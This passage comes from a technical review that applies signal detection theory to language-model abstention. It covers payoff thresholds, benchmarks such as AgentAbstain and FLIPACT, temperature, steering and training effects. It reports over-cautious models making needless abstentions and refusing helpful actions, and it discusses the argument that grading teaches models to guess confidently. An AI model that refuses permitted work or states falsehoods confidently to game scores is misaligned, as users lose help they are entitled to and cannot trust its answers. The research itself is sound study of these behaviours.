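log-odds of "below" = 24.4x − 1.95

where x is the signed size difference. It crosses one half at 1.95/24.4 = 0.08, and for equal circles the model says "below" one time in eight. Suppose blur halved the slope to 12.2 and left the other number unchanged. The crossing point would double to 0.16, yet the model would still say "below" one time in eight for equal circles. Anyone who reported only the crossing point would conclude that the bias had doubled.

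The drift is in the opposite direction when sensitivity rises. Dong and colleagues attribute part of the movement toward zero in larger models of the same family to this effect. A study should therefore report the slope and offset along with the crossing point.

### The best threshold for a given penalty

The first section's formula for the best answering threshold, k/(1 + k) for a penalty of k points, extends to any payoffs. If a correct answer earns R, an abstention earns A and a wrong answer loses L, then answering at confidence p earns pR − (1 − p)L on average. This beats abstaining when

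p > (A + L) / (R + L)

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) credits Chow (1970) with the underlying result that such a rule is optimal. In the two-choice model, the corresponding raw cut is

|x| = ln[(A + L) / (R − A)] / d′

For fixed payoffs, the best policy thus keeps the confidence threshold constant and widens the raw cut as d′ falls.

Different payoffs can imply the same threshold. A penalty of 4 with nothing for abstaining gives a threshold of 80%, and so does a penalty of 1 with 0.6 points for abstaining. An ideal observer would treat the two schemes alike, but language models may not. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports that a 2026 study, I-CALM, found that models' willingness to answer depended far more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for errors. A result from one scheme may therefore not hold for a mathematically equivalent one.

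### Crossing degradation with payoffs

The most informative design tests every degradation level under every payoff. For instance, five levels of corruption might each be tested with penalties of 1, 4, 9 and 19 points for wrong answers, which put the best confidence threshold for answering at 50%, 80%, 90% and 95%. Each of the 20 combinations needs both answerable and unanswerable questions.

Each cell gives one point on an ROC plot. If the penalties move only the criterion, the four points at one degradation level lie on a single curve. If degradation reduces sensitivity, the curve is lower at higher degradation levels, but if it changes only the criterion, all levels share one curve.

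All this fails if the penalties don't affect whether the model answers. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering almost every question on three benchmarks, even when the penalty made abstaining the better choice for most of them. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes frontier models as "effectively penalty-blind" when penalties are stated in the prompt, although training with different penalties did produce different answering policies.

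Models responded better to penalties in other experiments. As the previous section described, Yang and Wang's nine-point penalty made Opus 4.8 reject every impossible disk. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites an experiment in which frontier models refused more as the penalty grew but still did not maximise their scores. They made better choices when the task was split into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected value.

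Researchers can also state the threshold itself. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options and told it to answer only above a certain confidence, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They then fitted a logistic model of abstention to the instructed threshold and the confidence measured beforehand. Apart from a small correction for question difficulty, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when

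instructed threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both in percentage points. Solving for confidence gives the threshold that GPT-4o actually applied:

| Instructed threshold | Threshold applied |
|---|---|
| 10% | 60% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 80% | 99% |

The instruction worked, but each additional 10 points in the instructed threshold moved the real threshold by only 5.6 points. GPT-4o was also too cautious at all three settings. The switch from abstaining to answering was gradual, so the real thresholds given here are midpoints.

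The same prompt barely affected Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers wrote 20 paraphrases of the prompt and chose the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%.

A pilot run should check that the payoff or instruction changes abstention on clean input. If it doesn't, a constant criterion c across payoffs is not evidence about the effect of degradation. Even then, the researcher can obtain a full ROC curve by applying different cut-offs to recorded confidence scores. That curve measures how informative the scores are, but it doesn't show the model's own threshold for abstaining.

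The results also need separate scores for answerability and correctness. A model can abstain because the question looks unanswerable or because its answer seems likely to be wrong, and a single confidence score can conflate these reasons. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model with a cap on its rate of wrong answers and a limit of 15% on the share of unanswerable questions it answered. Within these limits, separate thresholds for answerability and correctness kept 75% of the correct answers, while a single confidence threshold kept 31%.

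### Weaker evidence and noisier evidence

Degradation can halve d′ either by halving the average strength of the evidence or by doubling its random spread. An observer with a constant confidence threshold responds identically to both. An observer with a constant raw cut does not:

| Input | Constant 80% threshold: abstains | Wrong | Constant raw cut: abstains | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, d′ = 2 | 33% | 4.5% | 33% | 4.5% |
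| Half the strength, d′ = 1 | 78% | 3.0% | 46% | 11.6% |
| Twice the spread, d′ = 1 | 78% | 3.0% | 24% | 19.9% |

If an observer abstains whenever its raw evidence falls within a fixed distance of zero, it abstains less often on noisy input than on clean input, because noisy evidence lands far from zero more often. A model that abstained less as its input got noisier would therefore show a strong sign of using the size of its evidence without adjusting for noise.

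For images, a researcher can vary the contrast of a pattern separately from the pixel noise on top of it. For the bridge passage, strength might be the number of sources that give 1931 rather than 1934, and reliability might be the error rate stated in the passage for such sources. The internal evidence may not follow these manipulations exactly, so the pattern of results matters more than the precise percentages.

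### Fitting and comparing the models

Once the data are in, the researcher fits several versions of the signal detection model. In the fullest version, both d′ and c can differ between degradation levels. In simpler versions, only d′ varies, only c varies, or neither does. The test statistic for a simpler version is

G = 2 × (log-likelihood of the full version − log-likelihood of the simpler version)

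When the simpler version has one parameter fewer, a G above 3.84 rejects it at the 5% level. With 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable passages at each of two levels, the models that opened this section give these values:

| Model | Only d′ varies | Only c varies |
|---|---|---|
| Confused | 0.0 | 28.1 |
| Cautious | 17.6 | 0.0 |

The data reject "only c varies" for the confused model and "only d′ varies" for the cautious one, but failing to reject a version doesn't prove it. The 95% interval for the cautious model's change in d′ runs from about −0.8 to +0.8, so the model could still have lost nearly a third of its sensitivity. An interval for each change, from the whole-question bootstrap described earlier, is more informative than the test alone.

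Rates of exactly 0 or 1 need the correction from the first section. The corrected d′ of a perfect score grows with the number of cases, as it did for Opus 5.5, so every degradation level should have the same number of cases. If the clean level had more cases than the degraded ones, the correction alone could make sensitivity appear to fall.

Unequal spreads can also make a criterion shift look like a change in sensitivity. Suppose the bell for answerable passages is 1.5 times as wide as the bell for unanswerable ones, and their peaks are 2.5 units apart, where a unit is the narrower bell's standard deviation. Moving the cut from 1.25 to 2.25 units above the unanswerable bell's peak raises the calculated d′ from 2.08 to 2.42, although neither bell has changed.

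To check for this, the researcher can plot z(H) against z(FA) at each degradation level, with one point per payoff condition. The points should fall on a line whose slope is the noise spread divided by the signal spread. The slope is 1 when the spreads are equal and would be 0.67 in this example. If it is far from 1, the study should report the area under the ROC curve instead of d′.

### When incentives change the slope or the lapses

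The design assumes that payoffs shift the criterion but not sensitivity. But a person who stands to lose more may look more carefully, and so become more sensitive. Zhang (2025), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, builds an economic theory on this idea, in which the observer must give something up to gain precision.

Let t be the stimulus, from 0 to 1, and p(t) the probability of choosing "right", which is the correct answer when t is above one half. The observer chooses the entire curve to maximise

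∫ [u(t) p(t) − λ p′(t)² / (p(t)(1 − p(t)))] dt

u(t) is the gain from choosing "right" instead of "left", which is −U when t is below one half and +U when t is above it. The second term, the cost of information scaled by λ, penalizes a response probability that changes quickly between neighbouring stimuli, since telling similar stimuli apart takes effort.

Writing p as (1 + sin w)/2 and setting λ to 1 simplifies the solution to

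w″ = −¼ u(t) cos w

with w flat at both ends. Below one half, u is negative, so w climbs faster and faster. Above one half, u is positive and the climb slows down. The result is an S-shaped curve that Zhang did not have to assume in advance. When the observer finds it worthwhile to acquire information, the curve also stops short of 0 and 1, so a standard fit treats the remaining errors as lapses.

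Zhang simulated the theory's predictions at four levels of U and fitted ordinary psychometric curves to the simulated answers. Between the lowest and the highest, these changed as follows:

| Fitted value | U = 20 | U = 160 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 7.8 | 15.8 |
| Lower lapse rate | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Upper lapse rate | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Crossing point | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Higher stakes changed everything except the crossing point. If language models behaved this way, a payoff meant to shift the criterion would also change d′, and the researcher could mistake the model's extra effort for an effect of the input.

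This is a theory with simulated data, and how far it applies depends on the language model. A model that answers in a single token does about the same computation whatever the payoff. A reasoning model can write more before answering, so a study should record how much it writes under each payoff.

Another check is to multiply all the payoffs (R, A and L) by ten. Scaling them equally leaves the best confidence threshold unchanged. If d′ still rises, the higher stakes have changed the model's effort or how it interprets the task.

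Another complication is that changing a reward can alter the error rate at one end of the curve instead of shifting the whole curve. In *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, rats judged whether a series of clicks or flashes was fast or slow and received water for correct choices. When researchers increased the water for "fast" by half, the rats made fewer errors on the fastest series but not on the slowest. Reducing that reward caused more errors on the fastest series only. In highly trained rats with almost no lapses, the same manipulation shifted the whole curve horizontally.

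Only three rats were tested with each direction of reward change, and the proposed explanation, that rats occasionally explore the less rewarding choice, may have no counterpart in a language model. But the same fitting error can occur with a language model. If a payoff changes the lapse rate on one side and the fitted formula holds that rate constant, the change will appear as a shift in the midpoint or slope. The researcher should compare fits with constant and varying lapse rates.

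A criterion that varies within the data can also look like a lapse rate. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* shows that pooling curves with different thresholds produces a curve that seems to level off below 1. Asking each question in a fresh conversation removes the influence of earlier trials, but pooling several prompt wordings could still create an apparent lapse rate. If one wording in ten greatly raises a model's threshold, the pooled curve will flatten near 0.9 until the evidence is strong enough for that wording too. Fitting each wording separately would reveal the different thresholds.

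### What cannot be identified near zero sensitivity

When d′ is zero, the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate, and c is only a transformation of the overall response rate. A model that attempts 31% of answerable and 31% of unanswerable passages has a c of 0.5. It could produce these data either by applying a strict criterion to useless evidence or by answering at random 31% of the time.

Answering thresholds become unidentifiable too. At d′ = 0.1, ideal observers with thresholds of 60% and 95% both abstain on more than 99.9% of two-choice questions. Nearly universal abstention at the most degraded level therefore can't show how cautious the model is.

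The crossing point fails most visibly, because t/k grows without bound as k approaches zero. Dong and colleagues accept an estimate only if the slope is at least 0.15 and the standard error of the crossing point is at most 2.0, on their scale from −3 to +3. Other scales need their own limits. If an estimate fails either limit, a study can still report how often the model answered each kind of question, but it should not attribute the rate to a criterion.

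### Two model updates in AgentAbstain

*AgentAbstain* provides a real example of two drops that look similar but have different causes. In July 2026, Liu and colleagues tested 17 models as agents in 42 simulated environments, where they could, for example, cancel flights, delete files or transfer money. The tasks came in 263 pairs, and the two versions in each pair differed in one detail. The agent should act in one version and refuse or ask for clarification in the other, perhaps because two instructions conflict or a necessary tool fails.

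Abstaining counts as the "yes" response in this benchmark, so a high c means a bias toward acting, the reverse of the passage example at the start of this section. The rates below follow from the published d′ and c:

| Model | Correct abstentions | Needless abstentions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 56% | 13% | 1.27 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46% | 8% | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71% | 21% | 1.37 | 0.13 |
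| GPT-5.5 | 66% | 9% | 1.78 | 0.47 |

Both newer models abstained less often on tasks that called for abstention, so a test with only those tasks would count both as getting worse. DeepSeek's sensitivity (d′) stayed almost the same while its criterion (c) rose by 0.27 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.41), so the main change was a greater tendency to act. GPT-5.5 also became more inclined to act, but it got better at distinguishing tasks that called for abstention from those that didn't. Its correct abstentions fell by 5 points and its needless ones fell by 12.

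Liu and colleagues say that one would expect the DeepSeek pattern from training that rewards action. That is plausible, but comparing two released models can't show which difference in their training caused the pattern. A flat d′ also doesn't establish that sensitivity is identical, because the 95% interval for each DeepSeek model is about half a unit wide.

The scoring could also affect c. An AI judge decided from the agent's final message whether it had abstained, so an agent that stopped without saying so counted as not abstaining. This happened in 17.5% of DeepSeek V3.2's runs on abstention tasks and 19.8% of V4 Pro's. That 2.3-point increase is too small to explain most of the 10-point drop in correct abstentions.

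A low d′ can have more than one cause in these tasks, because agents have to find some of the evidence themselves. In tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, DeepSeek V3.2 never came across it in 19.6% of runs, and saw it but carried on in another 36.1%. Both count as misses when calculating d′, but only the second is a failure to act on evidence the model had seen.

Liu and colleagues also tried to make three models more careful. A mild instruction allowed the agent to ask or decline. A strong one, which they wrote with the benchmark's categories in mind, listed checks the agent had to make before acting.

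| Model | Instruction | d′ | c | Needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 1.49 | 0.85 | 5.4% |
| | Mild | 1.72 | 0.42 | 9.9% |
| | Strong | 1.90 | 0.24 | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | 1.32 | 0.76 | 7.6% |
| | Mild | 1.35 | 0.38 | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 1.80 | 0.40 | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 1.73 | 0.01 | 18.8% |
| | Mild | 1.79 | −0.34 | 29.1% |
| | Strong | 1.77 | −0.65 | 40.7% |

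For Opus 4.7, the instructions moved the criterion and left sensitivity almost unchanged. Because the criterion started near neutral, the extra caution under the strong instruction reduced the share of pairs with both versions right from 59.1% to 51.2%.

The mild instruction also shifted DeepSeek's criterion with little effect on sensitivity, but the strong one seems to have improved sensitivity. Compared with the mild version, it raised correct abstentions from about 62% to 69% and reduced needless ones from 14.5% to 9.5%. Moving along a single ROC curve cannot do both, whatever the spreads of the two bell curves. Each prompted result comes from one run per task, so part of the difference may be chance. But an improvement in d′ makes sense, because the strong instruction also told the model which problems to look for.

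## What moves a model's criterion, and does its sensitivity stay the same?

Changing payoffs or instructions can distinguish a criterion shift from a loss of sensitivity only if the change affects the criterion alone. The strong instruction in *AgentAbstain* moved only the criterion for Claude Opus 4.7, but for DeepSeek V4 Pro it also seemed to raise sensitivity. Researchers have also tested changing the temperature, warning the model that one response is risky, stating a confidence threshold, and directly altering the model's internal activations.

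### Temperature

Temperature looks like a promising way to move the criterion, because it changes the response probabilities but not the logits. Cacioli tested it in March 2026 and registered the predictions before collecting data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Base (which was not trained to follow instructions) each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials in all. The analysis treated right answers as signal, wrong answers as noise, and the average log-probability per token as the evidence. If temperature moved only the criterion, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) should have stayed within 0.016.

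It moved much further than that. These are the results for the 5,000 trivia questions:

| Model | AUC at T = 0.1 | AUC at T = 2 | c at T = 0.1 | c at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.738 | 0.809 | −2.85 | −2.07 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.620 | 0.764 | −2.88 | −2.56 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.751 | 0.857 | −2.51 | −1.43 |

The base model's accuracy fell at the same time, from 59.2% at the lowest temperature to 33.6% at the highest. At a low temperature the model nearly always gives its most probable answer, so even its mistakes have a high probability and are hard to tell from its right answers. At a high temperature it sometimes samples an unlikely token and might date the bridge to 1874. That error lowers accuracy, but the answer's low probability makes it easy to spot, so the AUC rises. Cacioli likewise attributes the rise to a wider spread of log-probabilities, not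 to better knowledge.

The change in c isn't quite a change of policy either, because the model applied no cut-off of its own. The analysis sorted the log-probabilities into 20 bins, using edges set from the data at T = 1 for every temperature. If a higher temperature makes the answers less probable, fewer of them clear any given edge and c rises. At the lowest temperature, the 95% interval for Mistral's c runs from −2.88 to −2.88, probably because almost all its answers were at the top of the scale.

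The bins also affect the comparison between models. Cacioli calls Mistral a better discriminator than Llama-3-8B-Instruct because its dₐ, a version of d′ that allows for unequal spreads, was 1.97 against 1.39. But Mistral's AUC at that temperature was lower (0.713 against 0.773), and its dₐ falls to between 1.45 and 1.59 when the bins hold equal numbers of answers. The grading is also a weakness, because a human check of 1,200 grades found that the scorer missed 30.1% of right answers. Cacioli assumes that these misses affect all conditions equally, but his later study found that they were twice as common for one model as for another.

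The experiment also measured how unequal the spreads are, using the slope of z(H) against z(FA), which is 1 when they are equal. The slope ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. At T = 1 on the trivia questions, it was about 0.6 for the two instruction-tuned models and 0.78 for the base model, which is close to the 0.80 typical of human recognition memory. Cacioli suggests that the spreads differ because some right answers are very familiar to the model and others barely familiar, while wrong answers cluster in between.

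That explanation is doubtful for the base model. Fitting the two bell curves directly to the same data gave a ratio of 1.17, so the wrong answers had the wider spread, as in the later study. The direction of the difference therefore seems to depend on the method.

### A risky response

Servajean and Servajean used the same models and two-way tasks as in their confidence experiments, but sometimes told the model that one of the two responses carried a high risk. The second response counts as yes, so a model that avoids the first has a low criterion, c.

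| Task | Model | c, first response risky | c, no risk stated | c, second response risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | −0.63 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Spoken or written | GPT-5 | −1.21 | −0.13 | 1.00 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | −0.43 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | −0.27 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
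| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | −1.43 | −0.03 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

GPT-5 moved away from the risky response every time, and by far more than the others. Its d′ on spoken and written sentences was 2.31 in the confidence experiment. At that d′, the shift in c from −0.13 to −1.21 means it gave the risky response to 48% of the sentences that called for it, down from 85%. DeepSeek and Mistral moved less, and each had one case in which it did not move away from the risky response. For DeepSeek, this was when the warning concerned the first response on the missing word, and for Mistral, when it concerned the second response on spoken and written sentences.

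Sensitivity mostly stayed the same between risk conditions. Of 27 comparisons of d′, 19 showed no significant difference, 4 showed a significant difference that might be too small to matter, and 4 showed a substantial one. Three of the substantial differences were GPT-5's: 18% on spoken and written sentences, and 37% and 41% on the missing word. GPT-5's sensitivity changed the most, and it also responded most to the warning.

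One possible reason is that GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, puts in more effort when a mistake is more serious, as in Zhang's theory. Another possible reason is unequal spreads. Confidence ratings collected in the same run would help distinguish these explanations.

A general request for caution worked less well on small models. When Cacioli gave the two instruction-tuned models a conservative system prompt, the criterion c moved by at most 0.11, while sensitivity dropped by 0.11 to 0.25. The models also refused 8% to 11% of the questions. The prompt seems to have disturbed how they answered more than it moved their criterion.

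### Instructed thresholds

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (March 2026), Kumaran and colleagues asked a model the same factual questions in four phases. In the first, the model had to choose one of four options, and the researchers recorded its confidence, measured from the answer logits. In the second, it could also abstain. In the third, they altered its activations, and in the fourth, they told it how confident it had to be to answer.

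GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right in the first phase, when it had to choose an answer. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence in the first phase was about 77%. Confidence predicted abstention roughly ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, its topic or how easily related text could be found on Wikipedia.

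Abstention rose only gradually with the instructed threshold. For a question on which GPT-4o was 80% confident, the fitted model described earlier implies these rates:

| Instructed threshold | Chance of abstaining |
|---|---|
| 0% | 18% |
| 50% | 53% |
| 100% | 85% |

A model that followed the instruction exactly would answer such a question at any threshold up to 80% and abstain at any higher one. The ideal weight for confidence would be 1. It was 1.80 in the earlier formula for GPT-4o, 1.49 for an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma 3 27B. The same stated threshold therefore sets a different criterion in each model.

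The instruction evidently changed the models' confidence. Confidence measured alongside the instruction had a correlation of −0.91 with abstention, while the threshold itself had one of only 0.11. With confidence from the first phase, a separate run with no threshold, the two correlations were −0.69 and 0.63. This suggests that the later measurement already reflected the threshold. The researchers argue that the instruction left confidence largely unchanged, because first-phase confidence still predicted abstention at every threshold. But the instruction could not have changed confidence measured in a run that didn't include it.

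Every question had a correct option, so the design also can't show whether sensitivity to answerability changed.

The third phase, the steering experiment mentioned earlier, tested whether confidence causes abstention or merely accompanies it. Kumaran and colleagues took 50 questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly, 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. They subtracted the second group's average activations from the first's. Adding or subtracting this difference while Gemma read new questions produced the large swing in abstention, which is good evidence that something in these activations controls abstention. However, the two groups also differed in how strongly Gemma favored the "abstain" option, so the difference in activations may partly reflect a willingness to answer.

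Steering also showed that Gemma's abstentions only weakly tracked whether its answers would be right. At one extreme of steering, it answered 93% of the questions and got 53.7% of those right. At the other, it answered 33.5% and got 59.2% of those right. Between the two, wrong answers fell by 68%, but right answers fell by 60%.

### A scale with a fixed zero

The value of c depends on the mix of cases in a test, so it is hard to compare across tests. In October 2026, Dong and colleagues released FLIPACT, the set of 1,880 questions behind the humidifier example. Its evidence scale has the same zero for every model.

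The state in each question has a value v, with 0 as normal. The tool changes it by an amount m. The evidence score is how much closer to normal the tool brings it:

score = |v| − |v + m|

The right answer is yes if the score is above zero. Here a blanket adds 1 to a person's temperature and an ice bath subtracts 2:

| Person's state | Tool | New state | Score | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
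| Slightly cold (−1) | Blanket | 0 | +1 | Yes |
| Slightly cold (−1) | Ice bath | −3 | −2 | No |
| Very hot (+2) | Ice bath | 0 | +2 | Yes |
| Very hot (+2) | Blanket | +3 | −1 | No |
| Slightly hot (+1) | Ice bath | −1 | 0 | No |

The first four rows need the same knowledge of what blankets and ice baths do, so a model with that knowledge must still read the state. Language models labelled the tools, and the rule computed the answers.

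The researchers tested 44 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In 21 models, with reasoning switched off, the fitted curve's crossing point fell within the scale. Their median rates of yes answers were:

| Score | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 14% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 52% | 46% |

The yes-rate rises in a step rather than gradually. Models responded to whether the tool pushed in the right direction, and no model said yes reliably more often at +3 than at +1. A step function predicted held-out answers about as well as the logistic curve. In nine of the 21 models the yes-rate never reached one half, so the point where the fitted curve crosses one half is extrapolated. Cautious and permissive models differ mainly in the height of the right-hand plateau, which an ordinary psychometric fit would treat as a lapse rate.

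The step lies between −1 and 0, one unit below the rule's boundary. All the questions with a score of 0 involve a tool that goes slightly too far in the right direction, like the ice bath for someone who is slightly hot. The models may be too lenient about such tools, or the rule may be too strict. When nothing was wrong to begin with, the median yes-rate was 8%.

### Cautious models and models that prefer "No"

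Eighteen of the 21 models were conservative, saying yes less often than the rule warranted. Errors in the tool labels don't explain this, because deliberately adding errors moved the criteria toward acting.

Sensitivity usually rose with size within a family, but the criterion depended more on the particular model. The curves for two versions of Mistral's 24-billion-parameter Small model, 2501 and 2506, cross one half at +2.18 and −1.10, respectively. The published scores imply that the earlier version approved 44% of the helpful actions and 22% of the others, while the later one approved 76% and 48%. Between the two versions, d′ therefore rose from about 0.6 to 0.8, and c fell from about +0.5 to −0.3. A developer can evidently reverse a model's bias between releases with only a modest change in sensitivity.

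A model can also look cautious because it likes the word "No". Dong and colleagues therefore reversed the question and asked, for example, whether using the tool was a mistake. A cautious model should now say yes. A model that prefers "No" will still say no, which this time counts as approval. If e is the evidence the model demands and b is its preference for "No", then

crossing point, normal question = e + b

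crossing point, reversed question = e − b

For Qwen3.5-27B, e was −0.17 and b was 3.24, so nearly all its apparent caution came from a preference for one answer word. Two other Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B showed the same pattern. The other 12 models in this test stayed conservative after correcting for word preference. A degradation study could use the same check by asking models both "Is there enough information to answer?" and "Is necessary information missing?"

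Even a corrected criterion may not reflect how cautious a model is across tasks. Among 18 models, sensitivity on FLIPACT correlated at about 0.7 with sensitivity on three of four other benchmarks. The criterion on FLIPACT had a near-zero correlation with the criterion on two of the four and a weak one on a third. The correlation with the fourth was 0.51, but three models accounted for most of it.

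### Moving the criterion from inside

Next, Dong and colleagues found a direction in each model's activations that separated its yes answers from its no answers, and added it while the model worked on When2Call, the tool-calling benchmark. Mistral-Small-24B's tool-calling rate rose from 37% to 55%, and its criterion c fell from +0.39 to −0.13. The rate for Gemma-2-9b, the reluctant model from the first section, rose only from 24% to 29%.

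Of 16 models, 11 shifted significantly toward acting. Only four of these passed every check, including the requirement that a model shift at least three times as far as it did with other directions of equal strength. Sensitivity (d′) stayed stable partly because the researchers considered only strengths that kept it within 25% of its original value.

They then moved the criterion permanently. Four models each learned to reproduce the output probabilities of their own steered copy on 940 questions, with no information about which answers were right. These are the results on the other 940 questions, with steering off:

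| Model | Slope before | Slope after | Crossing point before | Crossing point after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | +2.33 | −2.11 | 60% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | +1.88 | +0.86 | 65% | 70% |
| Gemma-3-12b | 0.36 | 0.35 | +2.17 | +0.30 | 59% | 61% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | +3.47 | +0.19 | 59% | 62% |

None of the changes in slope was significant, but this doesn't show that the slopes stayed the same. An equivalence test ruled out a change of more than 0.12 for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12b. It was inconclusive for the other two models, including Mistral, whose estimated slope fell by more than a quarter.

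Other benchmarks provide better evidence that sensitivity stayed about the same. On all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers could score, c moved toward acting. On the five benchmarks where they could calculate an AUC, it stayed within 0.02 of its original value. Qwen3-8B's AUC on QuestBench fell by 0.01 after training, even though its d′ rose by 0.72. The d′ rose because the model moved along an ROC curve with unequal spreads, not because its sensitivity improved.

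The training mostly increased the models' preference for "Yes". Qwen3-8B approved 30 percentage points more actions than before with the normal wording, but 11 points fewer with the reversed wordings. On When2Call, where the answers are letters, c moved by only 0.04 to 0.07 in the four models. A second kind of training, which taught two of the models only to favour "Yes", moved c less than the first kind did on the two benchmarks without yes/no answers. So some readiness to act carried over to these benchmarks, but only a little.

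Acting more often raised accuracy on benchmarks where the model had been too cautious and usually lowered it where the model had been too ready to act. The largest drop was nearly ten points, for Mistral on When2Tool, a test of judging whether a task needs a tool.

Training on the right answers, by contrast, changed both sensitivity and criterion. It raised the slope by 0.5 to 1.2 and accuracy by 17 to 24 points, and brought the crossing point close to zero. The gain in sensitivity did not carry over to other benchmarks.

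Reasoning, which many users can switch on, raised the slope in models with up to 4 billion parameters. In most larger models, it left the slope about the same but made the model more likely to act. For example, Qwen3.5-27B's crossing point fell from 2.67 to 1.57.

### Does grading teach models to guess?

Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks with no penalty for wrong answers reward guessing. Under such grading, the best confidence threshold for answering is zero. By their argument, developers who train and select models by these scores will end up with models that guess and state falsehoods confidently.

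Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Guessing raises its average score from 60 to 64 but adds an average of 36 wrong answers. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, guessing would score 28 on average and abstaining would still score 60. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error, so that a model gets the best expected score by answering only when its confidence exceeds t.

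The argument predicts that ordinary grading makes models readier to answer (a lower criterion, c), but not necessarily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (sensitivity, dₐ). Cacioli's comparison of Llama-3-8B with and without instruction tuning seems to fit. At T = 1, the tuned model had a lower c (−2.40 against −1.92), meaning it was more confident overall, and almost the same dₐ (1.39 against 1.45).

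This is weak support, though, because instruction tuning involves much more than graded questions, and both models answered whether or not they were confident. Whether sensitivity stayed the same also depends on the task. When Cacioli offered four options for 2,000 of the questions, the tuned model got 97.5% right and the base model got 80.4%.

Training may well produce a habit of guessing that an explicit warning overrides in some models but not in others. GPT-4o withheld more than half its answers to questions that all had a correct option, which seems to contradict the argument that models learn always to guess. But the prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, followed by "It's better to be safe than sorry." With the same prompt, Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of the questions, so Kumaran and colleagues left it out of the analysis.

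The conservative models in FLIPACT are not counterexamples either, because "No" is a full answer there and earns a point when it is right. A rule that gives nothing for abstaining therefore does not favour "Yes". The training experiments are more relevant, because they show that training on a few hundred yes/no questions can shift a model's criterion on other tasks. Dong and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards does the same, but they did not test it. *Honesty over Accuracy* is more relevant still, because it found that training with different penalties produced different answering policies. This finding supports the claim that rewards can set the threshold, but not the claim that ordinary grading explains the thresholds of released models.

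One could test this directly by training copies of one base model under different penalties and measuring d′ and c on both answerable and unanswerable questions. If only c differed, grading would have changed only the models' willingness to answer. Better grading would then help most where confidence already separates right answers from wrong ones. For a model like Gemma 3 27B on these factual questions, raising the threshold would remove right answers almost as fast as wrong ones.

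## Does confidence fall as text evidence is removed?

An answering threshold can protect users from errors on damaged input only if the model's confidence falls when its accuracy does. In most experiments with text, confidence falls as evidence is removed, but much less than accuracy does.

### Passages cut short

In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, van Buuren (2026) tested gpt-4o-mini on 400 paragraphs from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, with one question per paragraph. The model received the whole paragraph, its first 50%, 30% or 10% by characters, or none of it. It answered each question ten times at each length, in one to three words, at a temperature of 0.7.

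Two scores summarise the ten answers. Agreement is the share of the most common answer, which van Buuren uses as a measure of confidence. Entropy measures how widely the answers spread:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answer k. Ten identical answers have an agreement of 1 and an entropy of 0. If one answer appears four times and three others appear twice each, agreement is 0.4 and entropy is 1.33.

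A model's answers should vary more as more of the passage goes missing. This standard for judging these scores comes from multiple imputation, a statistical method that fills in missing data several times and treats the spread of the results as uncertainty.

They did for many questions, but not for all:

| Case | Questions | Full passage | No passage | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | 54 | Right | Right every time | Which team represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50? |
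| Biased | 41 | Right | The same wrong answer every time | What does AFC stand for? |
| Uncertain | 175 | Right | Varying answers | What was the theme of Super Bowl 50? |
| Other | 130 | | | |

Any measure based on repeated sampling, including semantic entropy, fails on the biased cases because it cannot distinguish a consistent wrong answer from a consistent right one. Of the 95 memorised and biased questions, 43% had a consistent wrong answer once the passage was removed.

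Some of these errors may come from ambiguous questions rather than false memories. Without the passage, gpt-4o-mini answered the AFC question with "Asian Football Confederation", which is what the letters stand for in another sport. Removing the passage also removed the information about which AFC the question meant.

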